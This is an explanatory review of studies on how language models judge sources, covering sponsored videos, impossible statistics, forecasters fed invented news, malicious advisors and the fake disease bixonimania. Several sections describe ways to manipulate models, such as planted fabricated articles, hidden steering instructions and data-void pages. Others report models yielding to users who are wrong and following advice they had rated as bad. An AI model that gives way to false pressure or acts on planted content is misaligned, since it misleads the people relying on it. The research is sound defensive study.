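Model A behaves well. Model B ranks the speakers correctly but discounts the stranger by only three points, so it would recommend the card to everyone. Model C trusts well-paid strangers most. GPT-4o's 0.94 correlation with people's ratings rules out C's mistake but not B's, because a correlation doesn't measure the size of the discount.

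A low score can also be misleading. The rational model considers only motives, so a language model that also weighs good information about the product will match its predictions less closely. None of the experiments compared the ratings with the products' actual quality.

### Three hundred sponsored videos

In the third experiment, Wu and colleagues took 300 random sponsorship messages from YouTube videos and had GPT-4o replace the brand names with generic descriptions, so that the models could not rely on a product's reputation. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3-70B rated the product, the value of the deal to the channel, and how much the channel cared about its viewers, each in a separate conversation. The researchers tried four versions of the prompt on each model. The 12 correlations with the rational model ranged from −0.01 to 0.19.

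Then they added one sentence to the prompt, asking the model to consider the channel's motivations for recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". All 12 correlations rose, eight of them by a statistically significant amount. The best was GPT-4o's when it answered a user directly without written reasoning, which rose from −0.01 to 0.31. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that the other accounts for. At 0.31, the rational model accounts for about 10% of the variation in GPT-4o's ratings, compared with 83% at the 0.91 correlation for the credit-card stories.

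Wu and colleagues tried two other sentences on GPT-4o, one about what the speaker was trying to achieve and one about whether the recommendation might be biased. Both generally helped less than the original sentence, though the first helped more in one of the four prompt versions. The original has an advantage in this test because it mentions intentions and incentives, the two things the rational model uses to make its predictions. Getting a model to consider them will raise its score whether or not its ratings become more accurate.

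Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse in scores on real text to distraction, and they have some evidence. With the extra sentence in place, they compared the shortest quarter of the transcripts with the longest. In one version of the prompt, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 on the short transcripts and zero on the long ones. But six of the 24 correlations in this analysis are zero to fourteen decimal places, which real ratings almost never produce, so the fitting probably failed there. In the eight comparisons without such values, the short transcripts always gave the higher correlation.

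Besides adding distraction, the move from stories to videos greatly narrowed the range of incentives. The stories included both a partner with nothing to gain and a stranger with $1,000 at stake, whereas all 300 channels had a sponsor. A narrower range lowers a correlation even when the rater follows the same rule. In the stories, a model could also compare the 16 speakers because it rated them all in one conversation, and the researchers repeated each question many times. It rated each video only once, in a separate conversation. I would expect people's correlations to fall under these conditions too, but Wu and colleagues report no human ratings of the videos.

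### An impossible statistic in a thread of four sources

Somebody who wants people to believe a false claim can also add precise figures to make it more convincing. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether such figures mislead models. They used Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and two open models, Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B.

Each model read an office chat in which four sources disagreed about a number, then gave its own best estimate. In one chat, an investment firm wants to know what share of customers a company keeps. A senior colleague and one of the company's customers both say 45%, a bank's research gives 48%, and an analyst who has studied 2,400 accounts says 75%. In some versions the analyst gives a believable uncertainty range of 72–78%. In others the range is 74.97–75.03%, which would take a sample of about eight million accounts.

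The researchers measured reliance on the analyst with what they call the Source Preference Index:

SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) ÷ (analyst's figure − average of the other sources)

The other three sources average 46%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 75% scores 1, and one that answers 65% scores about 0.66.

With the analyst alone against the other three, and averaging over three such threads, Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 when the statistics were valid and 0.67 when they were impossible. Across the six models, adding impossible statistics to a description of the analyst's method gained about 74% of the extra reliance that valid ones did. Yet when the models reviewed the analyst's message by itself, as statistical reviewers, they named the impossible margin in 95–100% of cases. (They also found something to criticise in every valid message, so the review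 was hardly discriminating.)

The averages hide a difference between the threads. Pradhan and Goley also calculated what share of the four sources' total influence belonged to the analyst, where 25% would mean equal weight. These are the figures for Opus 4.5:

| Thread | Flaw in the impossible version | Named the flaw when reviewing alone | Analyst's share, no statistics | Valid statistics | Impossible statistics |
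|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | Margin far too narrow | 100% | 60% | 72% | 60% |
| Advertising returns | Significance level the design can't reach | 15% | 66% | 77% | 80% |
| Disease prevalence | Correlation higher than such data allow | 96% | 74% | 75% | 84% |

In the retention thread, Opus 4.5 gave the impossible margin no more weight than no margin at all, and Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 did nearly the same. This is reasonable, though a strict checker would also trust the analyst less for reporting it. The advertising thread is weak evidence of neglect, since Opus 4.5 seldom recognised that flaw even when looking for one. The disease thread is convincing evidence, because Opus 4.5 could nearly always name the flaw but still gave the source more weight when it reported the impossible correlation than when it reported the valid one.

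Where the models' written reasoning was available, they questioned the figures in only 12–29% of retention threads and less than 7% of the others. Even after questioning the margin in the retention thread, they endorsed the analyst 48–77% of the time. In one disease thread, Opus 4.5 wrote that a correlation of 0.97 might reflect overfitting, then cited the same figure as a reason to rely on the source. Neither turning reasoning off in four of the models nor turning it on removed the problem.

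The comparison changes two things at once, because a reviewer looks for errors while a participant in the thread has to produce a number. To see whether instructions could close the gap, Pradhan and Goley added a checklist that named the exact kinds of flaw in the experiment. They concluded that it produced blanket scepticism. Their own figures are a little kinder than that:

| Model | SPI without checklist: impossible / valid | SPI with checklist: impossible / valid |
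|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.26 / 0.54 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.70 / 0.81 |

The gap in trust between valid and impossible statistics widened in every model. But Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 also trusted sound evidence considerably less, and Qwen and OLMo trusted the impossible figures more. A real fact-checker wouldn't know in advance which flaws to list.

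The same experiment varied whether sources had a conflict of interest. Disclosing one shifted the SPI by 0.018 on average, while describing a sound method with valid statistics shifted it by 0.445. The gap is weaker evidence that models ignore motive than it looks, because many of the disclosures were poor. An advertising agency's hope of doubling its fee is a real conflict, but an epidemiologist's remark that the same model had predicted the spring surge is closer to a recommendation. The models may have ignored the disclosures because many gave little reason to discount the source.

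### Scepticism and discrimination

A prompt that makes a model reject more false claims may only have made it reject more claims. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two effects. For a fact-checker, the hit rate is the share of false stories that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true stories that it flags. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well it tells the two apart, and response bias, c, measures how reluctant it is to flag anything:

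d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. Suppose a developer starts with the first of these invented checkers and tries two new prompts.

| Checker | False stories flagged | True stories flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |
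| Prompt 1 | 80% | 40% | 1.1 | −0.3 |
| Prompt 2 | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0 |

Both prompts catch 80% of false stories, but Prompt 1 does so only by flagging more stories overall, including twice as many true ones as the other prompt. A developer who tested the checker on false stories alone would miss this difference.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied this to models under pressure from a user. They first found questions that each model answered consistently, some rightly and some wrongly. A simulated user then disagreed, pushing for a wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong. Giving way to a user who was right counted as a hit, and giving way to one who was wrong counted as a false alarm. The user insisted, claimed expertise, repeated the demand or cited a textbook, but never gave an argument.

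All the models except two versions of GPT-6 Luna accepted at least 79% of valid corrections, but this doesn't by itself show open-mindedness, because several of them also gave way to wrong users. Llama 3.3 70B did so 96–100% of the time, DeepSeek-V3.2 55–97%, and the three Ministral 3 models 53–81%. The GPT-6 models gave way to a wrong user in at most 25% of conversations and had a d′ of 1.5–1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek had a d′ below 0.9.

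Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way than plain disagreement did. It also lowered d′ in four, even though the textbooks were real when the user was right and invented when the user was wrong, which should have made these cases easier for a model that recognised real books.

Basta and colleagues then instructed three models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable grounds supported the change. When a user claimed authority, the instruction cut how often Llama gave way to a wrong user from 97% to 11%, but it also cut how often Llama accepted valid corrections from 99% to 38%. Llama's d′ improved under some kinds of pressure, partly because it had given way almost every time without the instruction. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to change its answer, and its d′ did not improve.

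The right and wrong answers came from different questions, which may have differed in difficulty, so d′ is only a rough measure of judgment. The users also had no stated motive. The difference between better judgment and uniform scepticism still matters in the other experiments. Marking down every YouTube product by 20 points wouldn't change a model's correlation with the rational model, so uniform scepticism can't explain the gain from the sentence about incentives. It could explain a fact-checking prompt's results if the only figure reported is how many fabrications it caught.

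### Newer models and realistic tasks

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Of four papers from 2026, three test other situations and none repeats the YouTube experiment, so nobody has measured directly whether newer models would do better on it. The newer work does show that some models now use what they notice about a source, while others still often fail to.

*What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) tests whether 13 models take account of a source's track record, which is often better evidence than its motive. Each model sees two sources that contradict each other, one of which was right in seven of its last eight reports and the other in four of eight. The researchers then swap the two records, keep everything else the same, and measure how often the model changes sides. If only two answers are possible, Bayes' rule gives odds of 7 to 1 for the better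 source, so a model that picks the more likely answer should switch every time.

| Model | Identifies the better record | Change in choices when the records swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | 88 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 33 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.8-27B could identify which source had been more reliable but hardly used that information. This weakness can sometimes be reduced. Restating the facts in the prompt raised the effect of reliability in Qwen3.5-27B from 1 point to 26, and organising them with a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64. The same treatment had no effect on the smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The scenarios were short and constructed, with the records spelled out, and Wu and colleagues' models had also done well in that tidy setting.

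Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Grok 4.5, on messier material. The models had to find a safe download among real malware sites, pick the best deal from real marketplace listings that included a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. Throughout, GPT-5 played an outside "advisor" that knew the right answer and sent suggestions. In the malicious version, the advisor had secret instructions to steer the model away from that answer.

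Without advice, the models solved about 71% of the tasks. Malicious advice lowered that rate by 41 points on average, and good advice raised it by 20. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 75 points on the malware sites but only 10 on the code. Doing well on a task without advice did not reliably protect a model from bad advice.

Robinson and colleagues also asked the models to score each suggested action from −1 (would defeat the purpose of the task) to 1 (would serve it perfectly). Malicious suggestions averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. So the models could often recognize bad advice when asked to rate it, but followed it anyway when they weren't asked. The researchers attribute this to naive trust, and they built a tool that makes a model evaluate each suggestion before acting. The study used only 24 tasks. The advisor's motive was hidden, so the models had to infer it from the advice, as an AI fact-checker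 usually must when reading an anonymous accusation.

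## Invented news in the reading matter of forecasting models

An AI forecaster reads recent news and estimates the probability of a future event, such as a central bank cutting interest rates by June. When nobody has confirmed or denied a story, the forecaster has to decide how much to believe it, as a fact-checker would. That decision affects the probability it gives, so researchers can add an invented story to its news and measure how far the probability moves.

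### Measuring belief with a forecast

In the basic test, a model forecasts an event from ordinary news, then forecasts it again with an extra article among its reading. The event lies beyond the model's knowledge cutoff (the date after which its training data contains nothing), so the model can't remember the outcome. No fact-checker has published a verdict for it to find, either. Because the same model answers the same question twice, its background knowledge mostly cancels out, an advantage described by Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*

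Once the event has happened or failed to happen, researchers can score both forecasts, but the outcome does not show whether the article was true. If an invented article reports that a company has lost a lawsuit, and the company's shares fall that week for some other reason, a model that believed the article gets credit. A single outcome is also weak evidence of how good a forecast was, since a person who gives 5% to an event that then happens may have had good reasons. Yuan and colleagues therefore compared the change in each model's forecast with the change in the average forecast on Metaculus, a website where people forecast events. No such average exists for an invented article, because no crowd has read it, so studies of fabrications mostly count how often forecasts switch to the opposite answer.

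In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the organisers of the ForecastBench test conclude that the best AI systems have probably caught up with people who have outstanding forecasting records.

### One invented article

Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, ran the test on Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.6 and the Flash versions of Gemini 3.7 and GLM-5.3. They used 183 questions about share prices over the next few days and 308 about sports, politics and economic figures, most of them from prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Each model forecast from five passages of genuine news, and then from five that included one invented report. The researchers chose in advance which answer the report would favour.

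Their main measure is reversal, the share of forecasts that had opposed the report and then moved to its side. They also counted changed decisions. For a share price, the decision is "up", "down" or "too close to call". For the other questions, it is whether the forecast is above or below 50%.

| | Stock questions | Prediction-market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed forecasts that reversed after the invented report | 82% | 74% |
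| Opposed forecasts that reversed without it | 17% | 5% |
| Decisions that changed after the invented report | 64% | 52% |
| Decisions that changed after a genuine article | 22% | 17% |

Every model followed the report most of the time. On stocks, the share of forecasts reversed ranged from 75% for Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash to 97% for Grok 4.20, which answered fewer questions. Even on the 83 stock questions where a model had made a firm forecast in the opposite direction, the report reversed 76% of the forecasts.

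Politics (88%) and economics (83%) were worse than sports (51%). A model may have a firmer prior about a football match because it knows the teams' records, but Zhang and Stadie did not test this explanation.

Reading more news weakened the effect of the invented report. The AIA Forecaster, which Zhang and Stadie rebuilt from its published description, has ten agents search separately and averages their forecasts. When the agents read the report, it reversed 54% of the forecasts it opposed, compared with 80% for forecasters that searched once. But with Grok 4.20 as the underlying model, the figure was 96%. Searching more widely also made the system more likely to find the report. The AIA Forecaster's own searches found it in 88% of runs, compared with 17% for a single search.

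None of this was visible in the average accuracy. On the stock questions, the models got the direction right 48% of the time before the report and 52% after it. Accuracy fell from 50% to 15% when the report happened to favour the wrong direction, and rose from 46% to 86% when it favoured the right one. The models sided with the report about 85% of the time in both cases, and the reports were right about as often as they were wrong, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. An evaluation that measured only a fact-checker's overall accuracy could miss the same fault.

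### Was it a mistake to believe the report?

Most news is true, so a forecaster that reads about a large fine should expect the company's shares to fall. A high reversal rate therefore does not prove that a forecaster is gullible.

Zhang and Stadie used the genuine articles to check whether any extra article would have had the same effect. On stocks, a genuine article typically moved the forecast by 0.2 percentage points and an invented one by 1.0, so most of the effect came from the invented claim. The comparison is less informative about whether the models were too trusting, because the genuine article was one the system's own search had passed over, while the invented one addressed the exact question and favoured one answer. An equally dramatic true report might have moved the forecasts just as far.

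The stronger reason to call the models gullible is that no other article mentioned the event. In one run, a forecaster built on Grok 4.20 predicted that Disney's shares would rise 1.4% over five days. It then found an invented report of a $2.5 billion fine and predicted a fall of 2.4%. Suppose that 98% of the reports such a system reads are genuine, so the odds that this one is genuine start at 49 to 1. Suppose also that a real fine would be so widely covered that the chance of finding no other mention of it would be only 2%. If the fine is invented, that chance is close to 100%. The lack of other coverage therefore lowers the odds to about 1 to 1, and a forecaster that gave each possibility equal weight would predict a fall of about 0.5%.

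The 2% is a guess, and it would be higher for a very new story or an obscure company. But to make the calculation, the forecaster only has to notice that a fine of this size should have left other traces, not prove that the report is false.

Models can make similar mistakes with genuine news. Karkar and Chopra (2025), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, asked four models 150 questions with and without recent news. One question was whether US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June. Without news, one model answered no, with 85% confidence. After reading headlines that such tariffs were "likely", it answered yes, and was wrong. The paper calls this rumour overweighting. A base rate would have helped, since governments float many more measures than they carry out by a given date.

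In their results, averaged over six subjects, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 63% to 66% with news, while the other three models' accuracy fell by 2–4 points. These changes amount to three to six questions per model, so they may be due to chance. All four models did better on finance with news, and none did better on technology.

Yuan and colleagues found nearly the opposite fault in six small models, whose forecasts moved much less than the Metaculus average when they read genuine news. Part of the difference may be because the models saw only the title and headline of one article, while the people on Metaculus could read anything. Together, the two studies don't support a simple rule that models trust news too much. How far a forecast moves seems to depend heavily on how directly an article answers the question, which is a poor guide to whether the article is true.

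### Spotting a fabrication and acting on it

Zhang and Stadie then tested whether four models could recognise the invented reports when asked. They showed the models each passage by itself, gave the date, and asked whether the passage was fabricated. The last column of the table applies the results to a hypothetical case in which 2% of articles are invented.

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged | Flags that would be right if 2% were invented |
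|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% | 9% |
| All four | 98% | 46% | 4% |

Only about 4% of flags would be right, for the same reason that most positive mammograms come from healthy women.

Zhang and Stadie's figures show that the models separated invented news from genuine news fairly well, although the paper concludes that a model cannot tell them apart. The overall rates give a d′ of about 2.1, which measures that separation, and a c of about −1, which means that the models were much too ready to call a passage fake. A model has no training data on events after its cutoff, so genuine recent news is also unfamiliar to it.

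The models did better when they could compare passages. When told that exactly one of five passages was invented, they picked it 94% of the time. The usual formulas predict about 82% for a d′ of 2.1, so seeing the passages side by side probably helped. The hint also told the models the base rate of fabrications, which they normally don't know.

It isn't clear how the models recognized the invented reports. A language model wrote them, and a separate detector of machine-written text rated about a third of the stock reports as unlike genuine news. If the models were also reacting to style, the 94% is weak evidence that they can judge whether an event is plausible, and they might do worse on false reports written by people.

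The models rarely expressed doubt about the invented news when the task was forecasting. An AI judge read the explanations they gave with their forecasts. In forecasts from a single search, 95% cited the invented event as a reason and 6% questioned whether it was real. Among the AIA Forecaster's agents, the figures were 77% and 4%. The standard prompt already contained the warning "Evidence may be incomplete or unreliable; weigh it critically."

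General warnings of this kind seem to do little. When Pradhan and Goley told six models to think carefully and evaluate all sources critically, the models' reliance on the analyst with impossible statistics changed by −0.02 to +0.08 on the Source Preference Index, where full reliance is 1.

Part of the gap between 98% and 6% is reasonable, although it looks like a failure to use an ability. If 2% of articles are invented, a flag from these models raises the chance that an article is invented only to 4%, so a forecaster would be right to change its forecast very little. In the experiment, where one passage in five was invented, a flag should have raised the chance to 35%, but the models had no information about how common fabrications were. A yes-or-no answer also discards information. The 94% suggests that a model could rank its sources from most to least suspicious, which would be more useful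 than flagging nearly half of them.

Zhang and Stadie also had the system delete every passage that the model flagged as fabricated and forecast from the rest. Reversals on 100 of the stock questions fell from 74% to 23%, close to the rate without any invented report, but the system also deleted a third of the genuine passages.

The AIA Forecaster has a supervising model that reads the ten agents' forecasts and looks for disagreements. In 29% of the runs with an invented report, the supervisor's explanation mentioned that the event rested on a single news report or was missing from other coverage. But the system lets the supervisor replace the average forecast only when it is highly confident, which happened in 10 of 300 runs, so these doubts were mostly discarded. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts events with a single source, but they have not tested it. The rule would also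 discount true events that only one outlet has reported.

In another experiment on stocks, models read two invented reports that pointed in opposite directions. The share of forecasts that were too close to call fell from 68% with ordinary news to 31%, whereas a cautious forecaster would have made more of them. The models mentioned the conflict in 83% of their explanations, but none of the 614 explanations hedged about the direction.

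Studies of other tasks and smaller models report similar gaps. In *Detecting Is Not Resolving*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) gave models misleading documents in multi-turn conversations about subjects such as health and finance. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, whether an answer acknowledged the contradiction was unrelated to whether the final advice was dangerous. The automated judges overstated the danger two- to fourfold compared with people, so the rates are unreliable, but a smaller human check supported the main finding.

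Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, added one misleading article to each of 489 questions for an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast. On 81% of the questions, the model followed the article in its forecast and cited it in its reasoning. On 15%, the model mentioned the article in its reasoning but resisted it. On only 2.5%, the model followed the article without mentioning it. A person who read the reasoning could therefore usually see which article to check.

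The same researchers found a possible reason why doubts in the reasoning change so little. They made a larger model from the same family answer with its reasoning left blank. On 67% of the test questions, it gave the answer that it most often gave after reasoning, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 points. If a model's answer is largely fixed before it starts to reason, a doubt raised partway through may not change it. But these are specialised forecasting models, and the result may not hold for the larger general models that Zhang and Stadie tested.

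None of these experiments checked whether a model's reasoning addressed who would profit from the story, although the questions about share prices would have suited such a test.

### The publisher's name

A reader who can't check a story can at least consider who published it. In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested whether AI forecasters do this. They used 500 questions from ForecastBench and forecasters built on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. One invented article per question moved 56% of the eligible forecasts across the 50% line. Five articles supporting a "yes" raised the average forecast by about 21 percentage points.

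Lu and Zhang attributed the same five articles to three sets of publishers: major news agencies, obscure websites, and the outlets that appeared most often in the news collection. The choice of publisher made no measurable difference to the forecasts, which rose by 0.215, 0.212 and 0.214 on a scale from 0 to 1.

But small models can respond to publishers in other settings. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models two conflicting claims about an invented person or thing, each attributed to a different kind of source. Eleven favored claims from both government agencies and newspapers over claims from private individuals and social media users. The 13 models included Qwen2.5-7B, which Lu and Zhang also used. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference.

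The difference may depend on whether claims conflict. When two claims are equally plausible and only one can be true, a model can choose between them only by comparing their sources. An unrefuted fabrication has no rival claim, so the model never has to make that comparison. The forecasting system may also have dropped the publisher's name when it condensed each article into bullet points before forecasting, since its instructions for that step did not ask for the name. If so, the forecasting step couldn't use it.

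When several articles report the same event, a model must also judge whether they are separate evidence. Larger models differ greatly in how much they take this into account. Zhang and colleagues tested models on conflicting sources and varied whether the reports came from independent observations. This changed GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.7's by 55, but GPT-6 Sol's by less than one, even though GPT-6 Sol followed the sources' track records perfectly.

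### A base rate that beat every forecaster

Only 15% of Lu and Zhang's 500 questions ended in a "yes". They scored the forecasters with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower is better. Someone who answered 15% every time would have a squared gap of 0.7225 on the questions that ended in yes and 0.0225 on the others:

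0.15 × 0.7225 + 0.85 × 0.0225 ≈ 0.127

No forecaster did as well, even without any invented news.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction-market prices | 0.074 | not given |
| Always answering 15% | 0.127 | 15% |
| Qwen, without news | 0.159 | 33% |
| Qwen, with news and a sceptical set-up | 0.184 | 39% |
| Hermes, without news | 0.192 | 42% |
| Hermes, with news | 0.226 | 48% |
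| Qwen, with news | 0.250 | 49% |

The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could know the 15% until the questions had ended. Still, any fixed answer from 0% to 32% would have beaten the best forecaster, and Qwen with news did no better than always answering 50%.

Given one question that ended in yes and one that ended in no, the models gave the higher probability to the one that ended in yes 71–75% of the time, whereas giving the same probability for every question can't distinguish the two. But nearly all their probabilities were too high, and reading the news made this worse. News articles tend to be about things that might happen, and these small models seem to have treated coverage of a possibility as evidence that it would happen.

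### A sceptical prompt and a stricter filter

Lu and Zhang tried to correct the forecasts with a second version of the Qwen system. In its prompt, they explained that most such questions end in "no" and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. They told the model to weigh base rates heavily, to be sceptical of single-source reports, and to move far from the base rate only for concrete, confirmed developments. A careful person would give similar advice. The second version also kept fewer articles because it required a higher relevance rating.

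| | Ordinary version | Sceptical version |
|---|---|---|
| Articles kept | Up to 10 | Up to 5 |
| Brier score on genuine news | 0.250 | 0.184 |
| Rise in forecasts after five invented articles for "yes" | 0.215 | 0.290 |
| The same, minus the rise after five balanced articles | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Eligible forecasts that crossed 50% | 74% | 77% |
| Invented share of the articles kept | 41% | 74% |

The sceptical version was more accurate on genuine news, but its forecasts shifted more when the news was invented. Lu and Zhang blame the filter, which checked articles for relevance but not truth, and removed genuine articles at a higher rate than invented ones.

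The experiment can't confirm this plausible explanation, because the prompt and the filter changed together. Lu and Zhang would have needed two more versions, one with the sceptical prompt and the loose filter and another with the ordinary prompt and the strict filter. Without them, we can't tell whether the prompt protected the model but the filter did greater harm, or the prompt did nothing. Either change could also explain the gain in accuracy. The prompt could have lowered the forecasts by stressing that most answers are "no", and the filter could have lowered them by letting through fewer articles, since forecasts rose with the number of articles a model read.

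One of their other figures is weak evidence that the prompt helped. When invented articles made up at least 75% of what the ordinary version kept, its forecasts rose by 0.39. Invented articles made up about the same proportion of what the sceptical version kept on average, and its forecasts rose by 0.29. But the 0.39 comes only from questions where invented articles reached the 75% threshold, and those questions may have been unusual.

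The word "susceptible" could also mislead here, because the sceptical version moved further mainly because it started lower. Its average forecast rose from 39% to about 68%, while the ordinary version's rose from 49% to about 70%. In this test, the sceptical version's Brier score after the invented articles was still slightly better than the ordinary version's (0.432 against 0.451), but its advantage had shrunk from 0.066 on genuine news to 0.019.

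The prompt's exception, which allowed large moves for concrete, confirmed developments, may have been part of the problem because an invented article can present its event as one. With five articles about the same event, the advice to doubt a single source no longer seemed to apply. In a run with the ordinary prompt, Qwen gave a 15% chance that Tether, a company that issues a digital currency, would become insolvent in 2025. After five invented articles, it gave 95%. Tether did not become insolvent that year. Lu and Zhang report that in cases like this the model cited the articles as "recent confirmed developments" and explicitly discounted the base rate. The model considered the base rate but had no reason to doubt that the developments were confirmed.

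## Invented diseases, products and rumours on the open web

In the forecasting experiments, researchers put invented articles directly into the material a model read. On the open web, a chatbot has to find an invented story before it can repeat it, and people can find the story too. In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, who does medical research at Sweden's University of Gothenburg, showed how far such a story can spread by making up an eye condition.

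### Bixonimania

The condition, bixonimania, supposedly turned people's eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. The team published two blog posts about it and two reports on a preprint server, a website where scientists post papers before peer review.

Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how chatbots responded to the invented disease, bixonimania, drawing on Chris Stokel-Walker's April 2026 *Nature* feature. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania an "intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might mean they had it. Some users had asked about the disease by name, but others had asked only about discoloured eyelids.

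In *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström told Feltman that the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled out the usual causes and mentioned long hours at a screen.

Even a chatbot that accepted the research should have been slower to suggest bixonimania, because sore eyes are common and the disease was reported to be rare. The April preprint, *Using Machine Learning to Detect Bixonimania* (2024), gave a prevalence of 1 in 90,000 people. It also reported a detector that caught 94% of cases and cleared 90% of healthy people. Among 90,000 people, the detector would probably find the one sufferer and wrongly flag about 9,000 others.

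Osmanovic Thunström designed the project to show students how material from the web gets into a model's training data. But the chatbots probably produced their earliest answers by finding the blog posts or the preprint through live search, in which case cleaner training data would not have prevented those answers. The preprint went online on 26 April 2024 and chatbots were describing the disease that month, while training a new model takes much longer.

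### Who would write this?

The team wanted any careful reader to see that the research was fake. These are the main clues in the April preprint and the May preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024).

| Clue | What would catch it |
|---|---|
| The lead author is Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly "lying loser" | Looking up the author |
| The authors work at Asteria Horizon University, which does not exist | Looking up the university |
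| The funders include the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation" and the "Galactic Triad" | Asking who paid |
| The April authors thank a professor at "The Starfleet Academy" for her lab on the USS Enterprise | Asking who helped |
| The April results include the words "this entire paper is made up", and the May trial recruited "fifty made-up individuals" | Reading the text |
| The name ends in "-mania", which doctors use for psychiatric conditions | Medical knowledge |
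| The May participants have skin types Q to Z, on a scale that runs from I to VI | Medical knowledge |
| The "blue light" has wavelengths of 500–700 nanometres, which is green to red | Physics |

A reader asking "who would write this?" would catch the clues in the first four rows. The funders are the strongest of these, because an honest author would hardly ever print such names. An unfamiliar university is weaker evidence, since most readers have never heard of thousands of real ones.

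Asking who would gain is less useful. Both preprints declare no conflict of interest. The April one reports that most patients recover after two weeks of wearing glasses that filter blue light, so a suspicious reader might rightly doubt the disease but wrongly blame a company that sells the glasses. Few people would have guessed that the authors wanted to test chatbots.

A reader can find the plainest clues without reasoning about motives, by reading as far as the methods or results. Neither abstract states that the study is invented, so someone who read only the abstracts would have had to notice the odd wavelengths or, in the May abstract, the skin types. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the text the chatbots processed.

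Some scientists don't seem to have read it either. In November 2024 the medical journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles under their eyes. One sentence describes bixonimania as "an emerging form" of the condition linked to blue light.

Osmanovic Thunström believes that this citation made the disease look more real to chatbots, which could now find it in a peer-reviewed journal. That is plausible, but she gives no before-and-after figures. The sentence added no evidence because it relied on the invented research, making it an example of circular reporting, as in the *Rolling Stone* case.

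The journal's editor retracted the study sixteen months later. *Retraction* (2026) cites three irrelevant references, "including one reference to a fictitious disease", and records that the authors disagree with the decision. The preprint server withdrew the May report on 10 April 2026, days after the *Nature* feature and almost two years after posting it. The report's page, now headed *Withdrawn*, cites "fabricated and non-authentic content". Several chatbots have since started to describe the disease as invented, which they could have done from the beginning because the preprints admitted it.

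Journals can accept invented diseases without any help from chatbots. The Scientist's *Tin Man Syndrome Paper Retracted, Author Admits to Fake Report* covers a case report in the journal *Medicine* about a man whose heart was in his abdomen. Its images seemed to come from a 2015 April Fools' paper. In August 2025 the journal retracted the report and five others with shared authors. A fake case report gives its author a publication and describes a patient whom readers can't examine, but so does an honest one. The recycled images, rather than the author's motive, exposed this report.

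### Pages planted in data voids

Bixonimania succeeded partly because nobody else had written about it. A data void is a search topic with little or no reliable material. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an imaginary children's supplement called Ulvexa. A promoter praises it in a parents' forum and urges others to look it up. When a parent asks a chatbot whether it is safe, the chatbot finds only pages that the promoter wrote.

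Considering the writers' motives would help this parent a lot. If nobody independent has written about a product, whoever is writing about it probably wants to sell it. The odd mix of sites and lack of familiar names in a list of search results might have made the parent suspicious, but a chatbot's fluent summary hides these signs.

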